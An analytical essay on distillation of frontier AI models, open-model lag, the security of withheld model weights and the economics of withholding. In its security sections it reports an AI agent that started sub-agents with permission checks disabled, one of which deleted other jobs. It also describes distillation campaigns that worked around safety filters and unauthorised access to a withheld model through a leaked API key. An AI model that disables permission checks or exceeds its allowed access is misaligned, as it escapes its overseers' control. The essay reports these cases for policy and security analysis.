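Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September and said that copying was the core of these companies' development, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale shows only that the companies thought copying was worth the effort, not how good their models would have been without it.

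Some of the dates in the agencies' advisory must be wrong. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 itself came out in January 2025. DeepSeek did release updated versions of both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the list.

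The most important claim concerns Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train it, and the White House made the same accusation in July. Fable went on sale only on June 9, and American export controls then kept it offline for nearly three weeks, so Moonshot had less than three weeks to query it before launching K3. Moonshot could hardly have built a model with 2.8 trillion weights entirely around Fable's answers in that time, but it could have used them in the last stages of training, when a few good examples can make a large difference.

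Anthropic's account doesn't quite match the government's. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu. It also says the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus. The government may have had other evidence, such as intelligence about what Moonshot did with the answers or about copies bought from resellers.

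The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained a good deal of text written by Claude, as one would expect if Moonshot had trained on its saved exchanges. But conversations with Claude are also common on the web, and a model can learn to call itself Claude from far less data than it would need to learn to program.

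*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers rejected the accusations about K3 for lack of evidence, and that some pointed to its technical innovations. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributed K3 to Moonshot's skill at scaling up familiar ingredients, including data, algorithms, model design and practice environments. American limits on chip exports have also pushed Chinese companies to build efficient models. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* says they make extensive use of "mixture of experts" designs, which run only part of the model for each query. A copier can't learn such a design just by collecting a model's answers.

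These explanations overlap more than the public argument suggests. Data is one of the ingredients Lambert lists, and some of Moonshot's data may have come from Claude. A company could also need both good engineering and a good teacher model. DSHR's Blog's *Distilling The Moat* (2026) points out that the Chinese companies already have strong models, so they need to copy only the skills they lack. It also suggests that a copier needs fewer exchanges as it gets closer to the frontier, because DeepSeek had needed only 150,000 and MiniMax 13 million. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks, which undermines that argument.

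The American companies and agencies have made a good case that the copying was widespread, but a much weaker one about how much it contributed to the copiers' models. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the copiers could run that test on their own models. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This fits the published experiments, but Anthropic gives no figures.

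Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It supports export controls on chips, and rapid Chinese progress might suggest that the controls aren't working. In the February post, it argued that this progress should not count against them because much of it came from copying. Moonshot has an interest in claiming credit for its own model.

### How far behind are the followers?

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, has measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his December 2026 analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka calculated the lag between the release of the earliest closed model on general sale that scored at least as well and the publication of the open model's weights. He used one fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index so scores from different years would be comparable.

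Most of the lags were between two and six months. Kimi K3 lagged by 95 days and its successor, K3.1 Pro, by 64. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. By then, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached 337. The lag grows after each release until a better open-weight model appears, so measuring it on release day gives its lowest value.

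Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, calculated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

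Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will do on new work.

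A short lag alone doesn't show copying. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out in mid-2024, before the period covered by the American accusations, and had a lag of only 71 days by Raschka's measure. Meta had plenty of chips and researchers, and isn't among the companies accused. But Amazon, which has at least as much money as the Chinese companies, had a lag of 175 days with its open-weight model Ergo. Perhaps the Chinese companies had better teacher models or were better at building models.

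### The months without Mythos

All of these estimates compare followers with publicly available models. They leave out any stronger model a company withholds, so followers can look closer to the frontier than they are. The months when Anthropic withheld Mythos give a rough idea of how much closer, and are also the closest thing to a test of whether withholding slows rivals.

Anthropic's staff had Mythos from February 24, selected partners had it from April, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on June 9. Followers kept improving their own models during this time. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that on April 30 the best open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index. The best closed model on sale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.

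The next table shows the age of the public model that each later follower could match. The first two lags come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the ordinary Artificial Analysis index, and the other two come from Raschka's fixed version. The dates in the third column follow from the lags.

| Follower | Released | Matched a public model from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | late April | mid-February | 2.2 months |
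| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | mid-June | early March | 3.4 months |
| Kimi K3 | late July | late April | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | early November | early September | 2.1 months |

The lag was longest in June and July, just after the Mythos restriction, but this is weak evidence that the restriction caused it. The difference is only about a month, four models are too few to establish a trend, and the two sources use different versions of the index. GLM-5.2 also did no better than a public model from early March, so any skill it lacked in June was already available in models that had been on sale for months.

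A more useful measure is how long followers took to reach the level of Mythos itself. On September 1 the best open-weight model was still two points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware. In early November K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. If Fable 5 is a fair stand-in for the original Mythos, followers caught up in general ability 12 to 21 weeks after the public got the model, and 27 to 36 weeks after Anthropic's staff got it.

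Anthropic therefore had this level of ability for six to eight months before any open-weight model matched it, including 15 weeks before the public release. These dates fit two explanations equally well. The followers may have needed Fable, or something like it, as a teacher. In that case they could start learning only in June, and a public release in February would have let them catch up as much as 15 weeks earlier. Or they may have caught up mainly through their own training and would have done so in the autumn anyway, in which case withholding Mythos did not slow them.

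There was no comparison group to help choose between them, because all the follower companies faced the same restriction at the same time. Nobody can observe how Moonshot would have done with access to Mythos from February. The followers also had other good teachers. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were on sale by the end of April, and Alibaba's campaign against Opus was running in May, while Mythos was still closed. The followers' computing power was changing too. The White House said that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which export controls restrict, and had used more of them in Thailand. More chips would have helped Moonshot catch up with or without a teacher.

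Hacking is a better place to look for an effect, because it was the skill that worried Anthropic most and Fable's filters still blocked it after June. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network. DSHR's Blog reports that K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models got to step 28.5. K3's general scores were much closer to theirs. One would expect this pattern if Moonshot had learned general skills from public models but couldn't get at their hacking skills.

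However, followers were already further behind in hacking before Anthropic withheld Mythos, its best hacking model. The British institute put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025, and at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. So the gap was narrowing even while Anthropic restricted Mythos.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by late October another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, as Mythos had done in the spring, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu had tried to copy hacking skills from Fable, whose filters blocked it, and then from another American company's best model.

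## Does withholding protect the weights, or make them a better target?

Withholding a model can make its weights harder to steal, because the company can keep them on fewer machines and give fewer people access. But it also makes them a more tempting target, because a rival who could have copied much of the model's ability by querying it must now steal the weights or make do with the weaker public model. Which effect is larger depends on how much the company tightens its security and who is trying to steal the weights. As of December 2026, the leading companies could probably keep out most criminals, but not the best government hackers.

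### Why an internal model can be harder to steal

The standard work on preventing the theft of model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, an American research organisation. The report recommends that companies keep every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people who can access them, both of which are easier when the model has no customers.

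A popular public model has to run in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance each year of getting the file out of any one data centre, and that the chances are independent. With 20 data centres, the chance of losing the file from at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

With two data centres, it is about 4%. The real difference would be smaller, because data centres often share software and administrators, and one stolen password might give access to all of them.

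The size of the weights also helps the defender. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and a thief working over the network has to send all of that out without anyone noticing. A company can make this harder by limiting how much data leaves its servers, but the limit has to be high enough to let the model's replies to customers through.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and each reply streams out at 300 bytes a second, or roughly 50 words. A service that writes 100,000 replies at once must send 30 megabytes a second. A thief using all of that capacity could copy the weights in less than 19 hours. If the company withholds the model and only 1,000 employees and programs use it at once, the limit on outgoing data can be a hundred times lower, and the same theft takes 77 days. The lower limit helps less if the company's researchers regularly move large files out of the same cluster,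 because a theft could look like their work.

RAND also notes that a model for sale usually has to be online all the time, which makes it hard to isolate. A company can run an internal model on a network with very few outside connections, and without customer accounts that an intruder could use to look for flaws in the software that serves the model.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that the work was worthwhile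 and that an intruder could have found many weaknesses before it was done.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report includes a scale that companies and governments now use to discuss how well a model's weights are protected. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a system could probably stop:

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who put in moderate effort or aren't after this target in particular |
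| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Levels 4 and 5 differ partly in how much effort the attacker makes. An intelligence agency has many targets and gives most of them limited attention. Level 5 is for the few it wants badly enough to use its best people and most closely guarded methods.

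RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It then estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable governments would have more than an 80% chance. These figures are rounded averages of expert opinion, and each covers a single method, whereas a government can choose from all 38 and needs only one to work.

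On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Brianna Rosen, a former senior official at the US National Security Council, told the Financial Times that neither company fully meets level 3, which she considers far below what is needed against a state like China. Ynet adds that the report gives no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

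Anthropic had already said much the same about itself. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in August 2026 that its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments with new methods of attack. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet stop the latter two groups. Level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so this is consistent with a rating slightly below it. The disclosure is better evidence than two anonymous sources because the company had little reason to understate its security.

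In their replies to the Financial Times, both companies accepted that the threat was serious. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for more investment and cooperation with the government, while OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Reaching the upper security levels will take time. In 2024, some of the measures RAND recommended for defending against the most capable governments were not yet feasible, and the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for level 5, appeared only in 2026.

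Each company has a single reported rating, so we can't tell from it whether internal models are better protected than public ones. Anthropic's new clusters suggest that some internal models now are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, reports that Anthropic had also adopted a few measures that RAND associates with level 4, such as allowing only approved programs to run.

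### Why an internal model may be no safer

Customers need only a model's replies, so a company can put the weights behind software that runs the model but never reveals them. Researchers need more access because they retrain the model, study its inner workings and test it without its safeguards. Each of these can create another copy or variant to protect. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of variant that companies keep for internal use, including models without safety training and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. These variants would be dangerous if stolen, and some may never go through the tests that would qualify them for stronger protection.

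A company could make its researchers ask permission for every experiment, but this would slow them down, which hurts the company when competitors are a few months behind. The delays would hurt most with the newest model, because more people want to work on it than on any other. A company might therefore withhold its best model from the public and still give thousands of employees and their AI agents access to it.

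An incident Anthropic disclosed in August shows how access of this kind can go unnoticed. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the company's logs nor its automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff noticed only because of the deletions, and a thief who copied a file would have left a much less obvious sign. Nobody stole anything, and Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident.

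A dishonest employee could also get the model to hand its own weights to a foreign government, a possibility raised in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. An internal model may be more useful for this than a public one because it is better at hacking, often has fewer safeguards and already runs inside the company's network.

Security promises don't always cover internal models. In 2025 Anthropic updated its policy for models that might help a moderately resourced state develop chemical or biological weapons. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that the company would add new protections "before rolling out that technology". A promise worded this way doesn't cover a model that the company never rolls out.

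OpenAI's safety framework is an exception, because it requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached, or is expected to reach, its "Critical" level of risk, whether or not the company plans to release it. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that an internal model can be considerably more dangerous than the public one without being classified as Critical. The essay proposes a simpler rule that would automatically require stronger security for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public model. Anthropic's recent delay is a partial step towards this, since the company raised its security requirements for starting to train a model, long before any release.

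### How access to Mythos leaked

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 is the best-documented test of whether a company can keep a withheld model to itself. The restriction failed almost immediately, though the weights do not appear to have been stolen.

The secrecy around Mythos had failed first, in March, when Anthropic's misconfigured publishing system exposed the draft announcement. Within days the company also accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Neither mistake gave anyone access to Mythos, but both came from ordinary carelessness, which limiting who can use a model would not prevent.

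According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, and used it regularly afterwards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says they got in through access Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. *The Day After Mythos* reports that they used information from earlier leaks to guess where to send requests to the model.

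Anthropic later described an incident that was probably the same one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the password that lets software send requests to a model. They could reach Mythos for about two weeks, which matches the time between the April 7 announcement and Bloomberg's report on April 21. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. It said nobody had taken weights or customer data.

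This was unauthorised use, not weight theft, and it ended when Anthropic withdrew the key. The incident is weak evidence about whether a thief could have reached the weights, which Anthropic protects separately, for example by requiring two people to approve access.

But the incident does show a weakness in withholding as a defence against copying. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and they make the copier's model noticeably better at dangerous or valuable tasks. Collecting that many in two weeks takes about 700 a day, and DeepSeek sent Claude more than a thousand times as many requests a day in July. The forum's members seem to have been enthusiasts and researchers, but a rival with the same key could have collected a useful training set from the withheld model.

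RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its early customers. Both companies had given outsiders the weights. A restricted release is much safer if partners can only send requests to the model, as with Mythos, because a careless partner then can't leak the weights.

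### The attacker's choice

Anthropic acknowledged in August that closing off other ways of getting at a model, for example with defences against distillation or stricter customer checks, makes theft more attractive. Withholding goes further than either measure, because it leaves outsiders with no legitimate access to the model.

A simple calculation shows when this would change an attacker's mind. Suppose that a company's best model is worth 100 to an attacker. If it is on sale, the attacker can copy it at a cost of 5 and recover 80% of its value. Trying to steal the weights costs 10 and works 70% of the time. These numbers are invented, and so are those for the two cases in which the company withholds the model and sells one worth 70 instead:

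| Case | Gain from copying | Gain from trying to steal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on sale | 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 | 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 | Copy |
| Best model withheld, same security | 0.8 × 70 − 5 = 51 | 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 | Steal |
| Best model withheld, fewer copies of the file | 0.8 × 70 − 5 = 51 | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 | Copy |

In the second case, theft becomes the better choice only because copying now yields less. Theft is no easier or more rewarding than before. In the third case, withholding the model has also let the company keep fewer copies of the weights, which cuts the chance of theft to 50% and makes copying the better choice again.

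In general, let $V$ be the value of the public model, $r$ the share of it that copying recovers and $c$ the cost of copying. Let $W$ be the value of the best model's weights, $p$ the chance of stealing them and $t$ the cost of trying. The attacker prefers theft when

$$pW - t > rV - c$$

Solving for $p$ gives the chance of success above which theft is the better choice:

$$p > \frac{rV - c + t}{W}$$

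With the best model on sale, this threshold is 85%. With a public model worth 70, it is 61%. Each point of value the company removes from the public model lowers the threshold by $r/W$, or 0.8 percentage points here. A company that withholds 30 points of value therefore has to reduce the thief's chance of success from 70% to below 61%. Otherwise, someone who would have copied the public model will try to steal the weights instead.

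The result depends on how good the attacker's own model already is. If it is worth 60, a copy worth 56 is no use to the attacker, while the stolen model would still add 40. So withholding gives the closest rivals the strongest incentive to steal, because they have the least to learn from the public model.

The calculation also treats copying and theft as alternatives, but an attacker can attempt theft first and fall back on copying if it fails. Write $K$ for the gain from copying, $rV - c$. Attempting theft first then adds

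$$p(W - K) - t$$

to what the attacker would have gained from copying alone. This comes to 7.5 with the best model on sale, 24.3 with the model withheld and the same security, and 14.5 with fewer copies. All three are positive, so an attacker who can do both will attempt theft in every case.

To deter this attacker, the company would have to push the chance of theft below $t/(W-K)$. That threshold is 40% with the best model on sale, but only about 20% with the model withheld. Withholding therefore roughly halves the chance of theft that the company can allow, and cutting that chance from 70% to 50% still leaves it well above the 20% threshold.

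Even so, withholding leaves this attacker worse off. The expected gain from attempting theft, with copying as a fallback, is 82.5 when the best model is on sale, 75.3 when the company withholds it, and 65.5 when the company also keeps fewer copies. Making one of the attacker's options less rewarding can't increase the attacker's overall expected gain. If a government would try to steal the weights anyway, withholding means that it can copy only the weaker model if the theft fails.

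Withholding backfires if theft does much more harm than copying. A thief can remove the model's safeguards and pass the file on. Suppose copying the best model does 80 units of harm and a successful theft does 300, while a failed attempt does none. If withholding leads an attacker to attempt theft instead of copying, and the attempt has a 70% chance of success, expected harm rises from 80 to 210. The argument for strong security therefore grows with the model's danger as well as its commercial value.

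### Who could steal the weights?

The 70% chance of success would be far too high an estimate for most attackers. A rival company without government help might have a 10% chance, in which case an attempt that costs 10 gains nothing on average, even before the rival compares it with copying the public model. Withholding the best model therefore doesn't lead such a rival to attempt theft. The rival keeps copying the public model or relies on its own research.

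The companies that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse of copying have mostly used false accounts, resellers and large numbers of queries. This takes money and organisation, but it is much easier than breaking into a closed network and removing terabytes of data. A company might have more success bribing an employee, which is why RAND recommends programmes to detect disloyal insiders as well as technical defences.

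Governments are the main concern. A capable intelligence service can combine hacking with recruited insiders and physical access, and it can keep trying after several failures. It might also value the weights differently from a company, because it could use the model for espionage or military work without selling anything. Anthropic has argued that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. If so, a government that wants to match or pass that frontier already has a reason to steal the weights, whether or not the best model is on sale.

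A government that tries to steal the weights may lose more from getting caught, through sanctions or retaliation, than it spends on the operation. The target's government can increase that loss even if the company can't. In the last calculation, raising the cost of an attempt from 10 to 25 would deter an attacker with a 50% chance of success, who would then lose 0.5 on average.

A thief must also be able to run the model, which RAND notes takes far fewer resources than training one. It requires computing power and the model's design, which may be possible to infer from the weights. But the strongest models can be expensive to run, as Mythos was at first, and export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. A thief with few chips might use the stolen model mainly to train smaller ones, which could learn from all of its output probabilities.

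Stealing a company's research methods may be an easier way to catch up than stealing its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that these methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology. If a company protects its weights but not its methods, a determined attacker may go after the methods. The attacker would still have to pay for training, so a rival with plenty of chips would benefit most.

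### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of a government stealing a withheld model is AI 2027, a fictional month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In it, an American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-2, a model that greatly speeds up the company's own research. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, citing the danger, though it also wants to concentrate on using it internally. The Chinese government orders its hackers and the spies it already has in the company to steal the weights. A monitoring system detects an unusual data transfer, but the theft succeeds. OpenBrain later sells the public a smaller version of Agent-2's successor.

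The story's argument has three steps. First, a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a rival government than to any customer. Second, keeping such a model from the public doesn't keep it secret from spies. Third, a company that can stop criminals but not governments will therefore have it stolen. The security ratings reported in December support the third step. The first is also plausible, now that companies rely heavily on their own models for research.

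None of this is evidence that such a theft is likely, because the outcome is invented. Another writer could have had the attack fail with equally realistic details. The story also doesn't show that withholding causes theft. In the story, China wants Agent-2 so that it can run large numbers of automated researchers without American supervision. It couldn't do that through an American company's website, so it would have had nearly as much reason to steal the weights if Agent-2 had been on sale.

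### Does announcing a withheld model invite attack?

Anthropic has been unusually open about withholding a model. In its August risk report, it disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of ability. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

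A thief deciding whether to break in could learn from this that the model exists, that nobody can query it, and that it is especially good at the work a rival AI company would most like to automate.

The effect of such an announcement depends on what the attacker believed before. Return to the case with a public model worth 70 and a 70% chance of theft. Suppose the attacker thinks it equally likely that the company has an internal model worth 100 and that it has nothing better than the public one. The file is then worth 85 on average, and trying to steal it gains

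$$0.7 \times 85 - 10 = 49.5$$

The attacker gains 51 from copying, so it keeps copying. If the company confirms that the stronger model exists, the gain from theft rises to 60 and theft becomes the better choice. Silence protects the company here, but only narrowly. An attacker who thought a stronger model was even slightly more likely than not would soon choose theft.

Outsiders rarely have much doubt that a company is withholding a better model. People who know about internal models talk to reporters, as they did in November. Companies also publish results from unreleased models. One OpenAI model made headlines in May for its mathematics, long before anyone outside the company could use it. The governments with the best chance of stealing a model are also the most likely to have their own sources inside the company. So secrecy mostly hides a model's existence from people who would have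 had little chance of stealing its weights anyway.

Those people can still cause trouble, as the Mythos forum did. Its members got in on the day of the announcement, which suggests that they went looking because of the publicity or the March leak before it. But they succeeded because a contractor's access was too broad and they could guess the model's address. Fixing those weaknesses before the announcement would have protected Mythos better than postponing it.

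A company can also reveal that a model exists without revealing how it protects the weights. Anthropic's August report described Model 2 and listed ten of the controls protecting its weights, including limits on outgoing data and hardware security keys. The public version left out the caveats on six of those controls, without indicating which six.

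## How do rivals and customers respond, and when does withholding pay?

A company that withholds its best model gives up the income from selling it. The loss is large because AI companies earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before others catch up. Withholding can lengthen that period, since copiers can't train their own models on the best model's outputs. But the weaker public model brings in less money each month, and the plan fails if a competitor soon releases a model as good as the withheld one.

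### The months when a model earns most

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June 2026 that companies recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, after which "competition emerges, and margins compress" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was objecting to government delays, but a company loses the same sales if it chooses to delay. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he has since joined OpenAI, which gains from quick releases.

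OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how short the earning period can be. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model. The computing power to serve customers cost about $4 billion, which left about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch.

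These figures show why a few extra months matter, but they don't prove that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because they cover all of OpenAI's products and some of the research will help later models. Sevilla and colleagues blame competition for GPT-5's short time in the lead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and withholding GPT-5 would have done little to prevent that.

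An invented example makes the choice clearer. Suppose a company earns 10 a month from its best model until someone else offers an equal one, and 2 a month after that. Copiers need six months to match a model they can query. If the company withholds its best model, it earns 6 a month from a weaker one. It keeps improving the weaker model with help from the internal one, so this income lasts until another company releases a model as good as the internal one. Over twelve months, the company earns:

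| What competitors do | Company releases its best model | Company withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else builds an equal model | 6 × 10 + 6 × 2 = 72 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| A competitor releases an equal model after three months | 3 × 10 + 9 × 2 = 48 | 3 × 6 + 9 × 2 = 36 |

If nobody else builds an equal model, the company earns the same whether it withholds its best model or releases it. If a competitor releases one after three months, withholding is worse, because the company earned 6 a month instead of 10 during its short lead.

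Other lengths of lead are easy to work out. Let $a$ be the number of months before someone matches the best model if the company releases it, and $b$ the number if the company withholds it. The totals for the year are $24 + 8a$ and $24 + 4b$, so withholding pays only when $b$ is more than twice $a$. In general, it pays when

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{H-L}{W-L}$$

where $H$ is the monthly income from the best model, $W$ is the income from the weaker one, and $L$ is the income after others catch up. Followers have typically been two to six months behind the best public models. On the figures in the example, an internal model would therefore have to stay unmatched for four to twelve months.

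Whether withholding could pay depends mostly on competitors who don't need to copy. Copiers can shorten $a$, but $b$ depends on how soon anyone can build an equal model without querying this one. Withholding therefore suits a company that is far ahead of every independent competitor but would quickly lose that lead to copiers. The leading American companies were not in this position in autumn 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Woolf (2026) judged the two models comparable in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

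The example leaves out two benefits of withholding. The company can find other uses for the chips that would have served customers, and its researchers have a tool that no competitor can buy. Suppose these benefits are worth an extra 1 a month while the lead lasts. Withholding then brings in 84 over the year if nobody else has an equal model, compared with 72 from releasing. But if a competitor releases an equal model after three months, withholding brings in 39, compared with 48 from releasing.

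Two companies with equally strong internal models could both gain by withholding them, but each would lose by doing it alone. Copiers could learn from the other company's model instead, so the company that withheld would lose income and gain little protection.

AI companies showed little sign of such restraint in 2026. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called for slower AI development in September. On September 22 their companies released new models within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, points out that these models were not a major step up in ability, so the companies could argue that they had kept to the spirit of the proposal. But they were still competing for customers.

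### The economics of a deliberately weaker product

Companies in other industries also sometimes make part of their output worse on purpose, so that they can charge different customers different prices. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) described this practice in *Damaged Goods* and found that it can leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs but whose remote control had a plastic cover over the necessary button. Some owners cut a hole in the cover. McAfee also posted parcels from California by two FedEx services to test a rumour that the company held back its slower deliveries. Three of the four second-day parcels sat in a Los Angeles depot for a day and then made the journey in one day.

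Suppose an AI company has two possible customers. An engineering firm would pay 40 for the best model and 12 for a weaker one, while a hobbyist would pay 10 and 8. If the company sells only the best model, it earns the most by charging 40, which the hobbyist won't pay. If it sells both, it can charge the hobbyist 8 for the weaker model. The firm would then gain 4 by buying the weaker model instead, so the company has to lower the price of the best one to 36. It earns 44 in total instead of 40, the firm saves 4, and the hobbyist gets a model.

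This works because the weaker model is nearly as good for the hobbyist but much worse for the firm. If both customers valued the weaker model 60% as much as the best one, the company could charge the hobbyist at most 6. The firm would gain 18 by buying the weaker model at that price, so the company could charge no more than 22 for the best one. It would earn 28, less than it could earn by selling the best model to the firm alone.

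McAfee's general condition compares what different customers lose. If $v$ is what a customer would pay for the full product, $\lambda(v)$ is what the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and $c$ is the cost of supplying either, then selling both pays when

$$\frac{\lambda(v)-c}{v-c}$$

falls as $v$ rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full product alone.

AI companies probably meet this condition, because the customers who pay most tend to have the hardest problems. This helps explain why the companies sell small models alongside their flagships. But small models are also cheaper to run, a saving McAfee's theory leaves out.

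But under this theory, a company has no reason to withhold the flagship. McAfee notes that a seller offering only one version would always choose the better one, because it can charge more for it. In the example, a company that sold only the weaker model would earn at most 16 instead of 44. To make up the difference, protection from copying plus any gains from using the best model itself would have to be worth at least 28.

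Claude Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with some abilities blocked, so it resembles a damaged good. But the two cost the same, so Anthropic was not using the blocks to charge customers more for the full version.

### Will companies keep selling their best models?

In April 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that soon only the companies that build the most powerful models would have access to them, and everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions. As The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* notes, Casado invests in Cursor and sits on its board. Cursor buys Anthropic's models and competes with Claude Code, so it has a lot to lose if he is right.

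The prediction has come only partly true. Leading companies do have stronger models than they sell, but in June the public got Fable, not a smaller distilled model.

In *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay, Anton Leicht also expected access to narrow, but for several reasons. One is copying, because he thinks a company will struggle to earn back its research spending if someone distils its model within six months. He expected companies to respond with stricter identity checks and more limited access.

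Scarce computing power is another reason, because every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could have served someone else, while selling one more copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. Leicht concedes that the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly, but he argues that this doesn't help people who need the best model, because each new one is expensive again.

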